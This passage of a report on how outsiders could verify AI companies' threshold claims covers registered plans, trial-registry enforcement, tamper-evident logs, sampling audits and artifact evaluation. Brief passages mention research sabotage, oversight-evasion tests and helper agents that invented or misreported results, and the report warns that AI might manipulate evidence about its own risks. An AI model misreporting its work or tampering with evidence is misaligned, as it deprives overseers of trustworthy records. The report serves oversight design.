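If the company files a plan before the data exist, the plan determines which analysis counts. Publishing every analysis also helps, but it doesn't settle whether the threshold has been crossed when the results fall on both sides of it, and outsiders can't tell whether any analyses were left out.

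### What changes when researchers commit first

In ordinary preregistration, researchers file a dated plan with a public archive and then carry out the study. They may still explore the data in other ways, as long as readers can tell the planned analysis from the rest.

Registered reports are stricter. A journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before anyone collects data. If it accepts the plan, it publishes the paper whatever the result, provided the researchers keep to their methods. They can make only minor changes later, and only with an editor's approval. Over 300 journals have adopted the format since *Cortex* introduced it in 2013, according to *Practical routes to preregistration* (2025). *Registered reports* (Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot, 2019) describes an earlier version that a parapsychology journal tried in the mid-1970s.

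In psychology, Scheel and colleagues found positive results in 44% of registered reports and 96% of ordinary papers. The 96% figure is hard to believe, because it would require nearly every hypothesis to be true and nearly every study to be large enough to confirm it. But some of the gap may exist because researchers choose registered reports for riskier ideas or for repeating findings they already doubt.

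The evidence for ordinary preregistration is weaker. *Preregistration in practice* (2023) cites two comparisons besides Scheel's. Schäfer and Schwarz found positive results in 64% of preregistered papers and 79% of the rest, and the median effect in the preregistered papers was less than half as large. Toth and colleagues found positive results in 48% of preregistered papers and 66% of the rest. Both sets of preregistered papers included registered reports, which may account for part of the difference. *Preregistration in practice* also compared 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar ones that weren't preregistered, and found no lower rate of positive results in the preregistered studies.

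The most likely reason for the contrast is that nobody enforces an ordinary plan, whereas a journal that has accepted a registered report checks changes to the plan and removes the reward for a positive result. Registered reports don't seem to be of lower quality than standard papers. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 standard papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports much higher for rigour and no lower for novelty.

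A company could copy this arrangement by asking an outside assessor to accept its plan before the data cut-off and promising to publish the verdict either way. The plan would have to set equally strict standards for both verdicts, because an AI company may prefer either one, whereas a psychologist nearly always hopes for a positive result.

### What trial registries achieved

Medical researchers have long registered tests whose sponsors have money at stake. The US government opened ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry of clinical trials, in 2000. In 2005, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors made it a condition of publication that trials be registered before the first patient enrolled. A 2007 US law required sponsors of many drug and device trials to post their results in the registry within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome, but the detailed rules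 came into force only in 2017.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of heart drugs and dietary supplements funded by one US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, the main measure used to judge the treatment. Of the 25 published from 2000 on, only 2 (8%) did. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, were registered before publication.

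Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than the primary one. If researchers had been free to choose their primary outcome after seeing the results, 12 to 14 of the 25 trials (48% to 56%) could have reported a success, which is close to the old rate.

The study can't prove that registration caused the drop, because other changes around 2000 could also have caused it. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out tougher comparison treatments by showing that trials used placebos about as often after 2000 as before (64% and 60%). A shortage of good new heart drugs is harder to rule out. Also, 18 of the 25 later trials were first funded before the registry opened, so most of them probably registered after they had started. Very large trials often show no significant benefit anyway. In *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* (2024), 33 of 120 (28%) showed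 a significant benefit on the primary outcome.

### Where the registries failed

A registered plan does little good if nobody compares it with the published paper. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) made this comparison for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals had endorsed a standard that requires authors to report every planned outcome and declare any change. The team looked up the plan made before each trial began, using archived versions of the registry entry where sponsors had altered it. They counted declared changes as correct.

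Even so, 58 of the 67 trials (87%) broke the standard. Authors correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes, more than five per trial, without saying that these were new. The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. Some editors appeared not to know that the standard allowed changes as long as authors declared them.

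These journals were not unusual. Goldacre and colleagues cite a 2015 review of 27 earlier studies of the same kind, in which the median share of trials with a discrepancy in a primary outcome was 31%. Eight of those studies examined the effect of the switches and found that they favoured significant results in half the trials. The results reported in the registry and the journal can also differ. In *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020) found at least one such discrepancy in 74% of the late-stage trials they checked in leading journals.

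Many sponsors don't report at all. *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) used registry data from September 2019 to follow up every trial identifiable as due under the new rules. Of 4,209 trials, 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all. The on-time rate had not improved since July 2018. Companies did better than universities and hospitals, and sponsors with many trials did far better than those with few. The US government did worst as a sponsor, reporting 31% of its trials on time.

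Later figures are not much better. According to *Retrieval-enhanced drafting of ClinicalTrials.gov data elements from clinical protocols* (2026), about half of the trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health between 2019 and 2022 reported on time, and up to 16–18% were registered late. In April 2026 the FDA, the US drug regulator, announced that 29.6% of the trials that very probably fall under the law had no results in the registry. It had sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. The comparable figure from 2019 was 36%, but this doesn't establish an improvement because, as King & Spalding's *FDA reminds sponsors and researchers to disclose clinical trial results* points out, the FDA did not disclose which years it had examined.

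The law has penalties, but the FDA hardly uses them. The fine can reach $15,107 a day, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices to More Than 2,200 Sponsors*, so a report one year late could cost $5.5 million. *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026) counts 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021, as of April 2026. In July, the list of formal notices in FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* pages showed no fine for any of the eight. When campaigners petitioned for tougher enforcement, the agency agreed to publish its preliminary warnings but would not commit to fines, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. The agency does still take some action: *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports letters to two more companies in October.

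People disagree about why reports go missing. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. Wicks and Clissold, who write about FDA law, think most cases come from missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion about who should file. Both explanations are plausible, and they call for different remedies. A fine deters a company that is hiding results, but a company that forgot to file needs only a reminder and a named person responsible for filing.

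### What carries over to AI companies

Journal editors could require registration because researchers needed to publish in their journals. AI companies can announce whether they have crossed a threshold without a journal, so someone else would have to enforce registration. An outside assessor could refuse to review any claim that wasn't registered beforehand, which would give companies some reason to register as long as they want the assessor's name on their results. The assessor would also have to check the registration dates. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* (2025) found that only 64% of 1,091 trials had been registered in advance, years after the editors introduced their rule.

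The registry should also keep every version of an entry. The COMPare team could detect undeclared changes only because the original plans were still available. An AI company that keeps its plan on its own website could replace the file, and readers might never notice.

Comparing plans with reports takes little work by the industry's standards. The COMPare team needed between one and seven hours per trial. If a threshold assessment took 70 hours, ten times the upper figure, and six companies each filed two a year, the work would take 840 hours, or about five months of one person's time. That person should not need the company's permission to publish, given how many of COMPare's letters were never published. In medicine, outsiders already do part of this job. The University of Oxford's Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science runs *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, a public list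 of overdue trials, because the FDA does not track compliance in public.

Deadlines are harder to enforce. A daily fine that would alarm a small biotech firm would matter little to a company that spends billions on chips, and a registry without legal force can't fine anyone. But if the rules treat an overdue report as a finding that the company has crossed its threshold, the company has a reason to file on time even when the result is awkward. This works only if the company would prefer a finding that it hasn't crossed the threshold.

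### A specimen entry

The following entry is for an invented company whose threshold, like Anthropic's, counts speed-ups the company expects as well as those it has observed. The entry covers only the comparison with the company's fastest past rate. The company would file separate entries on what caused the speed-up and how fast it would have progressed without AI.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and date | Entry 4, first version, 11 January 2027 |
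| Person responsible | The head of risk assessment, by name |
| Claim | The company expects its capability index to be rising at least twice as fast as its fastest past rate by the data cut-off. The threshold wording is the one in force on 11 January 2027 |
| Data cut-off | 30 June 2027, dating each model by its internal deployment |
| Models | Earlier group: Avocet, Bittern, Curlew and Dunlin (2022 to 2024). Recent group: Egret and Falcon (August and December 2026), and every later model that most staff can use by the cut-off and that beats all previous scores |
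| Already known | The earlier group rose 10 points a year. Falcon, the best model so far, scores 140. Staff have no scores for later models |
| Analysis plan | Index version 3, with today's list of benchmarks. Fit one straight line to each group and divide the recent slope by the earlier one. Calculate an 80% range. Report three further analyses: with the recent group starting six months earlier, without the largest model, and without benchmarks that resemble training tasks. Only the main ratio decides |
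| Decision rule | Crossed if the ratio is at least 2. Not crossed if the whole range is below 2. Unresolved otherwise, or if the recent group has fewer than four models. While the result is unresolved, the company takes the precautions that apply after crossing. It "expects" to cross if it puts the chance at 50% or more |
| Forecast | A 60% chance that the verdict is "crossed". Best score by the cut-off: 151, with an 80% range of 147 to 155. The forecast lapses if the company uses less than half the training compute it now plans |
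| Date due | 31 August 2027, whatever the result |
| Confidential fields | Names of benchmarks, because developers could train models on them. Scores of unreleased models, because rivals could see how far the company has got. The outside assessor sees both now. The public sees each score when the model comes out, or on 30 June 2028 if that is earlier |
| Amendments | None |

The field for what is already known matters because every company has seen some results before it writes its plan. This one has seen the scores of six models and may have chosen its baseline with them in mind. The plan can't undo that, but it stops the company from changing the baseline after it sees how the next models perform.

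The entry also lists future models by a rule instead of by name, so the company would have to include any record-setting model that most of its staff could use. If it could pick the models in June, it might leave out a disappointing one or argue that a very strong one was only an experiment.

The company must also publish the three further analyses, whose results may differ from the main result. If the main ratio is 2.1 but falls to 1.5 without the largest model, the verdict is still "crossed", but readers will know how much it depends on one training run.

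### How a forecast becomes testable

Anthropic's policy doesn't define how likely a crossing must be, or how soon it must come, before the company "expects" it. The example company has set the probability at 50% and the date at 30 June. Since it puts the chance of crossing by then at 60%, in January it has to treat the threshold as met, and it cannot later say it was only mentioning a possibility.

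The company's forecast about scores can be checked even if the final verdict is unresolved. It predicts that the best model will score between 147 and 155 at the end of June. The best score is now 140, and would rise to about 145 by then at the old pace of 10 points a year, or to about 150 at double that pace. A score of 145 would be evidence that the company expected too much. A score of 158 would mean that it underestimated its progress, and anyone relying on its next forecast should allow for that.

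A 60% forecast can't be proved wrong by a single outcome, but a series of forecasts can be scored. One common method takes the difference between the stated chance and what happened, counting a crossing as 1 and no crossing as 0, and squares it:

score = (forecast − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. The company would score (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if it crosses the threshold and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 if it does not. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so a company that averages more than this over many forecasts is doing worse than if it had answered 50% every time.

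With two entries a year, this record would take a long time to build up, so the company could also forecast each new model's index score before testing it. That might produce ten or more forecasts a year, which would show whether its staff can predict their own progress, as an "expected to cross" claim requires. The forecasts would also discourage loose talk. An executive who tells investors that the threshold is close, while the registry lists a 10% chance for the coming year, will have to explain the difference.

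A forecast can also influence its own outcome. If the company slows its research because it expects to cross the threshold, and then does not cross it, the forecast may still have been good. The condition about training compute deals with the most obvious version of this problem. But the company could also use that condition to excuse an embarrassing forecast, so the assessor should check whether compute really fell and who decided that it should.

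### When the plan goes out of date

AI may change too quickly for a plan to last even six months. A benchmark that separates models well in January may be close to saturation by June.

A company can foresee much of this and write it into the plan. For example, it might commit to dropping any benchmark on which two models score above 95% and replacing it with the next one on a reserve list it fixed in January. Following such a rule is not a deviation, because nobody chose the replacement after seeing its effect on the ratio.

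If a problem comes up after the plan is registered, the company should add a dated amendment. For example, if staff discover in April that one model found a benchmark's answers online, the company adds a note with the date, the reason, the new procedure and the scores that staff had already seen. The final report then gives the ratio under both the old and the new plan. Goldacre and colleagues similarly amended their protocol as problems came up, and stated in their paper that they had not planned two outcomes added at the end of the study. An amendment made after staff have calculated the ratio deserves much less trust, so the verdict should follow the original plan in that case.

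The objection is stronger for a first assessment. When METR examined Anthropic in 2026, much of the evidence was so ambiguous that nobody could have written a sensible plan without exploring it first. But that exploration produced a baseline and a method. Anthropic could now register the method and apply it unchanged to the models it has built since, which would show whether the estimate of about 2 holds up on data that wasn't used to choose the analysis.

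### Sealed and delayed entries

Companies will also object that a registry entry reveals secrets, such as the scores of unreleased models, but most of an entry is much less sensitive. Code names, a cut-off date and a formula for comparing slopes do little to help a rival build a better model.

The company can file a sealed entry for the sensitive parts. It gives the complete plan to an outside assessor, and the public sees a shorter version with the date on which the rest will appear. A cryptographic fingerprint can later prove that nobody changed the file.

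A company could cheat by depositing ten sealed plans with ten different baselines and, once it has the results, opening only the one it likes. The registry should therefore number sealed entries publicly and open all of them on the due date, including any the company has abandoned.

Hiding even one field can prevent outsiders from finding out whether a sponsor owes a report. ClinicalTrials.gov, for example, keeps confidential whether a trial belongs to certain applications to the FDA. DeVito and colleagues had to leave trials out of their audit when that information would have determined whether the law covered them. A threshold registry should always publish the claim, the cut-off, the decision rule and the due date, even if it keeps every score secret.

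Delayed release works best when it has a fixed end date. US law lets clinical trial sponsors postpone reporting their results with a time-limited certificate, mainly for products that the FDA has not yet approved. In 2019 such certificates covered 666 trials, about 14% of those past the ordinary deadline. An AI company has a similar reason to wait until it releases a model. But it may never release some models, so the specimen entry also sets a final date a year after the cut-off.

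If a company registers an assessment only when it has a strong new model, competitors will learn to watch the registry for signs of one. The company can avoid this by filing on the same two dates every year, whether or not it has anything new to test.

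## The records a company would have to keep

A registered plan stops a company from quietly changing its analysis, but the data needed to check the result may no longer exist. Staff delete old files or leave, and two years later everyone may have forgotten who proposed an experiment. The company therefore has to decide early which records to keep, and store them in a form that an outsider has reason to trust.

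### Which record answers which question

| Record | Question it answers | Who could receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores of released models | Has progress sped up? | Publishable |
| Benchmark scores of unreleased models | Did progress speed up before the public could see it? | In confidence |
| Internal deployment dates | Which models reached staff early enough to have caused a speed-up? | In confidence until release, then publishable |
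| Compute spent on training and on experiments, listed separately | How much of the speed-up came from extra chips? | In confidence |
| Staff numbers by month | How much came from hiring? | Publishable |
| Code history, with AI or human authorship of each change | How much of the coding does AI do, and does its code last? | Code stays in the company; totals are publishable |
| Agent transcripts | What did AI do, and did it report its results accurately? | Stays in the company |
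| Experiment proposals and outcomes | Who suggested each experiment, and how often did AI's suggestions work? | Stays in the company; success rates in confidence |
| Decisions to accept or reject AI work | How much of AI's output was usable, and how much checking did it need? | In confidence |

Transcripts and experiment records are the most sensitive because they contain the company's methods, including failed attempts that a rival would otherwise have to repeat. An outside assessor might still read them on the company's premises. Even where the contents stay secret, the company can publish a list of what it holds. METR included a similar list in its October assessment of Anthropic, a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

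Scores and totals can show that progress sped up and help rule out some causes. To work out AI's share, an assessor also needs the detailed records in the lower half of the table.

Those records are far more useful if every entry has a project number, because otherwise an assessor has to guess from dates which entries belong together. If a company improves its training method in March, for example, the assessor can use the number to find the transcript in which an agent proposed the change, the records of two failed attempts by staff in January, the chip-hours each attempt used and the name of the person who approved the final code.

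Companies should store the raw data, not just summaries, because summaries depend on definitions. Anthropic's figure of more than 80% AI-written code covers code merged into its codebase. According to The Decoder, the company's leaders put the share above 90% when they include scripts and experimental code. Anyone with a record of whether a person or an AI wrote each change could calculate both figures.

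Old records matter as much as new ones because most thresholds depend on how today's pace compares with an earlier one. A company that starts keeping records in 2027 can't measure how long a typical project took in 2023.

### Fourteen proposed metrics

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics that a company could calculate from such records, surveys and tests. The metrics cover how much of the research AI does, how fast AI is improving, and whether people can still oversee the work. The paper recommends most of them to particular groups and rates how sensitive each is.

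| Metric | Recommended to | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| AI's scores on research tasks | Companies | Low |
| Trials comparing AI, people, and people with AI | Companies | Low to moderate |
| Tests of whether oversight catches an AI told to sabotage research | Nobody in particular | Low to moderate |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour | Nobody in particular | Low to moderate |
| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given performance | Nobody in particular | Low to moderate |
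| Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | Companies; third parties to design them | Low |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Companies; governments; third parties to design surveys | High |
| How researchers divide their time | Companies; third parties to write the software | Low to moderate |
| Share of AI's work later found to have defects | Companies | Moderate to high |
| Incidents of AI subverting research | Companies; governments | Moderate to high |
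| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Companies; third parties to estimate it | Moderate to high |
| How the company divides its compute | Companies; governments; third parties to estimate it | High |
| Compute as a share of research spending | Companies; governments | Moderate |
| What AI may do without human approval | Companies | Moderate to high |

The recommendations focus on neglected metrics. Governments would set up confidential reporting and might publish only industry-wide totals. Third parties, such as nonprofit research groups, would estimate what they can from public sources, for example by finding some headcounts on LinkedIn.

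Two of the metrics would provide missing evidence about what caused a speed-up. Kwa's estimate of uplift at Anthropic depends on the share of the day researchers spend coding, which time-tracking software could measure. Staff may object to the software unless it leaves out private activity. A breakdown of compute between experiments and training runs would help test Tadepalli's argument that extra compute for experiments explains much of Anthropic's acceleration.

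Other metrics are easy to calculate but hard to interpret. Suppose a company spends $6 billion on compute for research and $2 billion on everything else, making compute 75% of the total. If chip prices rise by half and nothing else changes, compute rises to $9 billion out of $11 billion, or 82%. The share would also rise if AI were replacing staff. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and recommend reading the metrics together.

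In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had asked Anthropic for evidence that would give earlier warning. Many of the 14 metrics would not provide it, since they measure automation that has already happened. They may also change little when research speeds up most. If AI does 90% of a job 100 times faster and people do the rest at the old speed, the whole job goes about nine times faster. Once AI does the last tenth equally fast, the whole job goes 100 times faster, though the automated share has risen only from 90% to 100%.

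Companies may also define tasks differently, which would make their figures hard to compare. Outsiders might find the figures difficult to verify because companies would collect most of the data themselves. Chan and colleagues suggest paying outside organisations to collect some of the data to a common standard. That would work well for surveys, but for code history and compute records, an outside organisation would still have to rely on the company's own logs.

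### Anthropic's central logs

Anthropic's plans go further than a list of metrics. Under version 3.1 of its policy, the company intends to use its central logs to find security threats, suspicious behaviour by staff or models, and training that conflicts with its published principles for Claude. Anthropic calls this an "eyes on everything" state.

Anthropic had still not finished the logs on 19 October 2026, when it updated its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it does not treat as hard commitments. The update kept the May version's target date of 1 January 2027. Anthropic had expected to finish most of the roadmap, including the logs, by the time its models could dramatically speed up research, which it thought could plausibly happen as soon as early 2027. It declared its research threshold met on 10 November, seven weeks before the logs were due.

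Central logs would be a large improvement, but Anthropic designed the goal mainly around theft, sabotage and manipulated training. A log designed to detect theft has to show who opened a file, but it might leave out who suggested an experiment or why a researcher discarded an agent's result. Adding those fields during setup would take much less work than reconstructing the information later.

### How an outsider can trust a log

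An outsider's first worry is that the company might rewrite its log after learning which answer it wants. A hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, helps to rule this out. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different string, and the string does not reveal the file. A company can publish the hash of its log today and show the log to an assessor next year. The assessor recalculates the hash, and if the two match, nobody has changed the log since the hash was published.

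Short entries need extra protection. If an entry holds only a whole-number score from 0 to 200, a rival can hash all 201 possibilities and see which one matches. The company therefore adds a long random number to the entry before hashing it, and reveals that number along with the score.

In an append-only log, staff can add entries but can't change or delete old ones. One way to detect tampering is to include in each entry the hash of the entry before it. Anyone who alters entry 500 changes its hash, which then no longer matches the copy in entry 501. A forger could hide this by rebuilding every later entry, which a computer can do quickly, so the company has to regularly send the latest hash to someone outside the company. If it does so every day, a forger can rewrite only the entries added since the last hash was sent without being detected.

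A trusted timestamp prevents backdating. An independent service receives a hash of the log, adds the date and time, and signs the result, without seeing the log itself. The same method can show whether the contents of a sealed registry entry were changed later.

The company can also arrange the hashes in a tree, which lets it reveal one entry without revealing the others. It hashes every entry, then repeatedly joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair until one hash remains, which it publishes. To prove that an entry was in a log of a million entries, it needs to supply only that entry and about 20 hashes.

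None of this shows that an entry was true when someone wrote it. For that, an assessor has to compare the log with records the company doesn't control, such as cloud invoices, electricity bills and payroll tax filings.

A hypothetical company runs 20,000 chips for a 90-day quarter, or about 43 million chip-hours. If each chip and its cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts, the site should use about 60 gigawatt-hours. Its electricity bill shows that amount, but its log lists only 30 million chip-hours, which would take 42 gigawatt-hours. The remaining 18 gigawatt-hours would be enough for about 13 million chip-hours. Some of that may have gone to chips that were switched on but idle, and the company should be able to explain the rest. The bill doesn't show whether the chips were training a model, running experiments or serving customers, so this check is better at finding unlogged work than mislabeled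 work.

### Checking a random sample

No assessor can read millions of entries, but a small random sample can reveal a common error. If 5% of entries are mislabelled, for example because they credit AI with code that a person wrote, each random entry has a 95% chance of being correct. The chance of finding at least one error in n entries is

chance = 1 − 0.95^n

For 59 entries this is 1 − 0.049, or about 95%. The figure hardly depends on the size of the log, so a sample of 59 works about as well for a log of ten million entries as for one of ten thousand. Detecting rarer errors requires a larger sample.

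| Share of entries mislabelled | Entries needed for a 95% chance of finding one | Time at half an hour each |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 7 hours |
| 5% | 59 | 30 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 150 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,500 hours |

If all 59 entries are correct, the assessor can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 5%, but not that it is zero. The calculation assumes that the assessor recognises every mislabelled entry. If they notice only half, they need 119 entries for the same 95% chance of catching at least one. They should draw the sample after the company has published the hash of the log, because otherwise the company could correct the sampled entries first.

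Random sampling is a poor way to check rare but important events. If ten entries out of 100,000 describe the year's biggest advances, a sample of 59 has a 0.6% chance of including any of them. An assessor should read all ten and sample the rest.

A sample from the log also can't include jobs that were never logged. To check for those, the assessor can draw 59 jobs at random from the cloud provider's invoice and look for each one in the log. If 5% of the invoiced jobs are missing from the log, the assessor again has about a 95% chance of drawing at least one of them.

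### Proofs and hardware checks

Some newer tools try to show where a record came from, so that less depends on whoever entered it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes one, FlashProve. The developer first commits to a particular model, much as it would commit to a log by publishing a hash. It can then produce a cryptographic proof that a response came from that model. The proof is a zkSNARK, which others can check without seeing the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

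When a company claims that its newest model failed a research test, an assessor could use such proofs to confirm that the answers came from that model and not a weaker one. The proofs would not show who wrote the instructions, how many other attempts staff discarded, or whether anyone used the answers.

The proofs also require a lot of computation. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the overhead as 70 to 95 times. Proving every response would therefore be impractical for most work, but proving one in a thousand would add only 7% to 9.5% to the computation used to produce the responses.

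Anthropic's *Previous goals* describes a separate prototype that runs on the company's ordinary production systems and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. While building it, Anthropic began to sign all its internal token traffic, the stream of text fragments going in and out of its models. The signatures have caught one harmless and extremely rare fault. They are useful against an intruder who tampers with the traffic, but an outsider still has to trust Anthropic if Anthropic holds the signing keys.

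*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) addresses the harder problem of how governments could check one another's AI projects without stealing secrets. It describes six layers of verification. Each could eventually work on its own, and together they would make cheating harder.

| Layer | What it could check | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Which models, data and code the chips ran | Solutions to several technical problems; suppliers that everyone trusts |
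| Network taps, which intercept data passing between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | Tested devices; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors, such as power meters, with trusted chips that repeat part of the work | Whether the declared work is reproducible and adds up to the total chip use | Solutions to several technical problems; usually a separate trusted cluster |
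| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff know about | Certainty that anyone will speak, especially if few people know |
| Interviews with staff | Whether people's accounts are consistent | A reliable way to detect lies |
| National intelligence | Whatever a government can discover by its own means | Findings that third parties can easily confirm |

The electricity bill in the example above is a crude version of the sensor layer. Baker and colleagues list several problems that still need research, including how to predict the power an AI job should draw. In July 2025 they expected that people could get round the chip, tap and sensor layers until research on these problems had made substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need much less preparation, so a company could start with those.

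The six layers also cover less than a threshold claim does. They concern work that uses thousands of chips for several months, whereas many experiments are far smaller. They verify technical facts, such as which code ran on which data, but an assessor still has to judge whether AI made the research faster.

### What no log settles

Hashes can reveal deleted log entries and invoices can reveal missing jobs, but some work leaves no log entry or invoice. Two researchers may solve a problem at a whiteboard, or one of them may ask another company's chatbot on a personal phone. If a company refused to run any experiment without a log entry, the log would cover nearly all its experiments but not the thinking that led to them.

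AI can also make the log less reliable. Kirgis and colleagues found helper agents that invented or misreported results, and Anthropic warns in version 3.1 of its policy that AI might one day manipulate the evidence used to assess its risks. An agent's account of its own work should therefore not be the only record. Separate software that the agent can't alter should save the raw output of each experiment.

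The hardest question is whether an idea came from a person or a model. A researcher might ask a model for 40 suggestions, reject 39 and rewrite the last one. The transcript would show every step, but people could still disagree about whose idea it was. A label such as "AI-proposed" hides that disagreement. A better record would show who first wrote the idea down, chose it, changed it and tested it.

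Suppose a company records 100 improvements this way. In 25 cases, an agent wrote down the idea first. In another 45, a person had the idea but an agent did most of the experiments. AI played little part in the remaining 30. AI's share is 25% if only first ideas count, and 70% if doing most of the experiments counts too. Both figures come from the same accurate log, so the company has to say in its registered plan which one it will use. The 25% is also uncertain. A researcher's instructions may have contained most of an idea that the agent wrote down first, and some of the ideas credited to people may have started in a conversation with an agent that nobody logged.

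## Re-running the evidence: lessons from artifact evaluation

A complete and accurate log doesn't show that the company analysed its data correctly, or that its model would do as well on other tasks. Someone has to run the work again to find out. Computer science conferences have organised such checks, called artifact evaluation, since 2011.

### How a committee checks a paper

After a conference accepts a paper, its authors may submit the code, data and instructions behind it. At EuroSys, a large computer systems conference, they also write an appendix that matches the paper's main claims to experiments. About three volunteers, mostly graduate students and early-career researchers, examine each submission. They check that they have the files and machines they need, then run the experiments and ask the authors questions anonymously. *Lessons Learned from Five Years of Artifact Evaluations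 at EuroSys* (D'Elia, Doudali et al., 2025) reports that committees have had 18 to 60 days from submission to decision. EuroSys' *Call for AEC Members* tells volunteers to expect 10 to 20 hours of work per artifact.

The EuroSys guide for evaluators, by Crooks, Pirelli and colleagues, tells them to read the code as well as run it, because a program can print the right numbers without doing what the paper describes.

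Papers that pass earn badges, which appear on their first page. Most conferences use the badges of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that publishes many of the field's papers. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* sorts the badges into three groups: available, evaluated and validated.

| Badge | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Artifacts Available | The authors have put the material in a permanent public archive |
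| Artifacts Evaluated – Functional | The material is documented, complete and relevant to the paper, and it runs |
| Artifacts Evaluated – Reusable | The material is functional, and so well documented and organised that others can build on it |
| Results Reproduced | Other people have obtained the main results, partly with the authors' material |
| Results Replicated | Other people have obtained the main results with material they made themselves |

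The badge groups are independent, so a paper can have an "Available" badge even if nobody has tried to run its code. Each conference also decides how close a reproduced result must be to the published one. The privacy conference PETS generally accepts a number within 5%, according to secartifacts' *Badges*.

### Machine learning's version

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, started a reproducibility programme in 2019. It encouraged authors to share code, had them fill in a checklist about their methods, and invited outsiders to try to reproduce papers. Sharing code didn't guarantee that anyone would examine it. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre et al., 2020) describes a survey in which reviewers answered 5,298 times that a paper came with code, but only 2,255 times that they had looked at it.

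According to the instructions reprinted in *FormCoach* (2025), NeurIPS now rejects papers that omit the checklist, but generally not for answering "No" to a question. Authors therefore have to disclose what is missing but don't have to supply it. Disclosure alone may still help. Conferences on language processing introduced a similar checklist in 2020, and Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, found that authors then reported more details of their experiments. Still, only 46% of submissions promised to release their code.

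The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC), in which outsiders try to reproduce published results, has become an official track at NeurIPS 2026. *MLRC 2026* invites failed reproductions as well as successful ones, which gives researchers some reward for finding that a result doesn't hold up.

### Does it work?

The best-known evidence that the field had a problem is Collberg, Proebsting and Warren's *Repeatability and Benefaction in Computer Systems Research* (2015). Of the 601 papers they examined, 402 had results that depended on code. For 32.3% of the 402, they could get the code and build it into a working program within 30 minutes. The figure rose to 48.3% with extra effort, and to 54.0% when they also counted code that its authors said would build. They never checked whether the programs gave the published results. *Understanding and Improving Artifact Sharing in Software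 Engineering Research* (2020) reports that other researchers disputed the study and that a re-examination reached different results.

Badges have spread since then, but unevenly. At EuroSys, 58% of accepted papers took part in artifact evaluation between 2021 and 2025, and about 28% earned the "Reproduced" badge. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) found that only 63 of 640 papers (9.8%) had badges and only 13.3% had no reproducibility problems.

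The benefits of artifact evaluation are modest. *A Retrospective Study of One Decade of Artifact Evaluations* (Winter, Timperley and colleagues, 2022) found that papers with artifacts don't generally get more attention, so authors have little selfish reason to take part. Materials with "available" badges do tend to stay online longer, according to *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026).

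A "Reproduced" badge does not guarantee that the next person can use the artifact. Mirkovic, Liang and Balenson (2026), in *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges*, tried 97 artifacts with the badge and got only 43 (44%) to work. Some were missing or lacked key parts, some needed resources that are hard to get, and others did not run within an hour. That is a harsh test, since the original reviewers had much more than an hour, but the study suggests that a company should have its analysis re-run soon, while the software still works and the people who wrote it are still available.

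Pineau and colleagues cite a study of 255 machine learning papers in which 85% of results could be replicated when the original authors helped, compared with 4% when they didn't respond. Authors who trusted their results may have been more willing to help, which would exaggerate the effect of their help.

### AI agents as reviewers

Volunteers are scarce, so researchers have begun to hand the work to AI. *Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that follows a detailed scoring guide. On 60 artifacts, its badge decisions exactly matched the human reference 70.56% of the time. By comparison, when two of the researchers independently applied a draft of the guide to 24 other artifacts, they agreed on the badge for only 54.2%. They reached full agreement on those artifacts after clarifying the rules, so much of the disagreement came from vague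 criteria.

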